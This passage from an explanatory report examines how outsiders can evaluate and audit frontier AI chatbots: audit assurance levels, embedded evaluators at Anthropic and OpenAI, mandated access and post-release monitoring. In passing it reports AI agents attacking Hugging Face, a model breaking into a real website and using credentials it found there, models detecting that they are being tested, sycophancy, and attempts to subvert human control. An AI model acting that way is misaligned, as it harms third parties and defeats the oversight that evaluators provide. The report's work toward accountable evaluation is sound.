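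Bucknall and colleagues found that methods for secure evaluation rarely consider the evaluator's privacy, and explored solutions that use cryptography or special hardware. One hardware option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read the data inside. The company would load the model and the evaluator would load encrypted questions. The enclave would release only the score and a signed statement of which software had run.

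This arrangement suits a single model better than a chatbot, which may send the question to a search engine, a memory store and other services that would all need the same protection. The company also couldn't check whether the evaluator was extracting instructions for a weapon. That is a minor concern for 1,000 questions about chest pain but a serious one for tests of dangerous capabilities. The method may therefore work best for low-risk tests, where companies currently have the least reason to offer it. Academics can already take a simpler precaution by holding back some questions and writing new ones for each round.

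### Audits with four levels of assurance

The remedies above would give outsiders better tools, but most still depend on the company's honesty. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose professional auditors who would verify companies' claims using confidential information and publish conclusions that others could rely on. The paper grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

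| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Baseline for all frontier AI; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company's risks, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
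| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Research and pilots; not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Research and pilots; not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors would interview staff and see a model's internal workings, its training processes, and records of computing use and management decisions. A few auditors could review the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise documents that the auditors are not allowed to read.

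Besides describing separate contracts and unannounced model substitutions, Brundage and colleagues note that published results often omit the exact test conditions, and that readers cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that external evaluators often get little time and limited information.

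The proposal also covers products that change after a test. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when any of them stopped being true. They would examine slow-changing areas such as management at intervals, review the company again after a major release or incident, and use software to watch for changes in API behaviour and settings. If this rule had covered ChatGPT in April 2025, earlier findings on sycophancy could have lapsed within days of the update that made GPT-4o more flattering.

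These audits would cover consumer products as well as dangerous capabilities, since the four categories of risk include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. The auditors would be accredited private organisations, commercial or non-profit. An academic could join one as a specialist but would gain no independent right to test. To prevent lenient audits, Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies. They also recommend a safe harbour for researchers who follow good practice.

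### The promises of September 2026

Companies took up part of this idea after OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

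On 18 September more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They asked for five things:

- evaluators who control their own reports, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings
- several evaluating organisations with different expertise, free to publish their disagreements
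- openness about methods, findings and terms of access, with redactions limited in time and subject
- protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unwelcome finding
- the same access as the senior employees who assess risk, including private conversations with staff

Anthropic announced its first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, the same day. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The forum's conditions allow payment as long as it does not depend on the findings. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so its independence depends partly on how much of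 that work involves Anthropic.

OpenAI then published its own principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include giving the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here just means AI. The accord includes independent audits but is voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

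Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Proposals under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that information a company considers a trade secret can also be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

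### What the companies have carried out

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, on which METR may comment |
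| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions; no publication about models that it uses only internally |

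*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms for METR, which are close to the forum's conditions on access and publication. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks.

OpenAI's pilots are narrower. The non-profit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

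Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though assessors can ask to speak to others. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that interviews with staff help outsiders see what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

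Even complete access under these agreements would not answer most questions about ChatGPT. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Apollo is looking for models' attempts to subvert human control, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work. None of the four evaluators has been assigned to test whether ChatGPT gives worse medical advice to uninsured people.

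*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, considers how to ensure that the results of such access are useful. An evaluator who tests an unreleased checkpoint at OpenAI learns little about the crisis notices in a health app. Access produces evidence for a claim when the evaluator can test the system the claim is about, choose a test that the company might fail, and publish enough for others to judge the result. Transluce may not meet the last condition for internal models, because only the board's committee would see its findings.

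OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo cannot finish before 2027. Transluce's six-week pilot began in early December, and Apollo announced its four-month pilot in mid-November. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord's six signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They set no date by which the auditors must finish.

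The forum's signatories say embedded evaluation complements broader access for independent researchers and does not replace it. Under the new arrangements, academics can read published findings and might get a place on an evaluator's team, but they gain no right to send automated questions to a chatbot.

### Legal duties and public contracts

Voluntary access also gives evaluators a reason to be cautious. Companies choose whether to admit them, so "you have to stay on their good side", an interviewee says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A legal duty to grant access would weaken that pressure. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recognised the need for access in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), but its recommendation created no such duty. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to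 keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits. How much these would help academics would depend largely on who qualified as an auditor and whether an audit had to include the consumer product.

The EU's Code of Practice already calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not define the word. A company could offer a week of API access when the evaluator thinks a month with the model's internals is appropriate. The code concerns severe risks from the most capable models, so a clearer definition would mostly help evaluators appointed to test for dangerous capabilities. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives vetted academics a right to data, but for ChatGPT that right will start in January 2027 at the earliest.

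Governments can also require evaluation as a condition of buying AI systems. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American law on procurement, performance measurement and evidence-based policy already authorises agencies to demand continuing evaluation instead of one-off tests. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audit requirements in public contracts, especially for health and defence. A hospital system that bought a chatbot could require the seller to let a university test the version its patients use. This would give academics access to deployed products without a new law, but it would cover only what public bodies buy, which excludes the free version of ChatGPT.

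### Monitoring after release

A test before release cannot measure how often a product fails in ordinary use. Medical regulators therefore require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, and Gorijavolu and colleagues propose the same for chatbots that give health advice. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can order the makers of certain devices to collect and analyse safety data systematically. European rules make such monitoring part of a manufacturer's quality management. Under their proposal, a chatbot company would monitor health conversations, report periodically on safety and collect data on real-world performance.

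Suppose a company drew 10,000 health conversations at random each month and reviewers found 20 dangerous answers. The estimated failure rate would be 0.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.12% to 0.31%. If the count rose to 40 the next month, the increase would probably not be due to chance. At two minutes per conversation, the review would take about 330 hours a month, which is full-time work for two people. Publishing the figures every month would give outsiders the real-world failure rates that they cannot get by testing.

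Gorijavolu and colleagues call the comparison with medical devices imperfect. One difference is that a device has a defined medical purpose, while a conversation with a general chatbot may turn from work to health. The company would need a rule for which conversations count as health conversations, and a narrow rule could hide failures. The company would also be judging its own answers, as OpenAI designed and runs its own health test, HealthBench. An outside auditor could check a sample, but academics would otherwise see only the published totals.

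OpenAI already monitors some categories of behaviour after release but has not published regular failure rates.

### Cost, security and gaming

Cost is a weak objection to the simpler remedies. If a product-equivalent endpoint added 10,000 tokens of hidden instructions to every request, a test with 7,290 prompts would cost about $160 instead of about $33. A thousand research teams could run the test every month for about $1.9 million a year in total. Engineering and support would add to this, but Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its partnership with Accenture. Embedded evaluators cost far more per study because they need staff time, secure offices and lengthy negotiations.

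The danger from outside testing depends on what access the testers receive. OpenAI described a third-party cybersecurity evaluation in which models were supposed to attack a simulated target without internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. One model broke into the real website and used credentials it found there. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts on how to make outside access safe. Their concerns apply to powerful models with their safeguards off. An endpoint with the same filters as the public app gives an attacker little more than an ordinary account does, apart from speed, which rate limits and vetting can control.

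Gaming is harder to prevent. A company could answer requests more carefully if it knew they came from researchers, or train its model for the test if it knew the questions. A model may also detect on its own that it is being tested. Researchers can reduce these risks by typing some questions into ordinary accounts, keeping part of the test secret and imitating real conversations. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected. Together, these precautions would make cheating more difficult and more likely to be discovered, though none is foolproof.

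The table shows which obstacles each remedy would remove if a company carried it out in full.

| Remedy | Limits on automation | Unannounced changes | Hidden personalisation | Unknown cause of a failure | Unknown real-world rate | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Yes | No | No | No | No | HackerOne's standard promise; the EU code protects some evaluators |
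| Product-equivalent endpoint | Yes | Only with version labels | Partly, with invented profiles | No | No | Not part of the three companies' research programmes |
| Version labels and change logs | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Anthropic logs its apps' system prompts |
| Disclosure of user signals | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Scattered notices, such as those on memory |
| Access to the middle layers | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Safeguard variants for SecureBio; visible switches from Fable to Opus |
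| Privacy for both sides | No | Partly | No | No | No | Mostly at the proposal stage |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | For appointed evaluators | Partly | If in scope | If in scope | If in scope | METR at Anthropic; four assessors at OpenAI |
| Monitoring after release | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Internal monitoring at OpenAI, without regular public rates |
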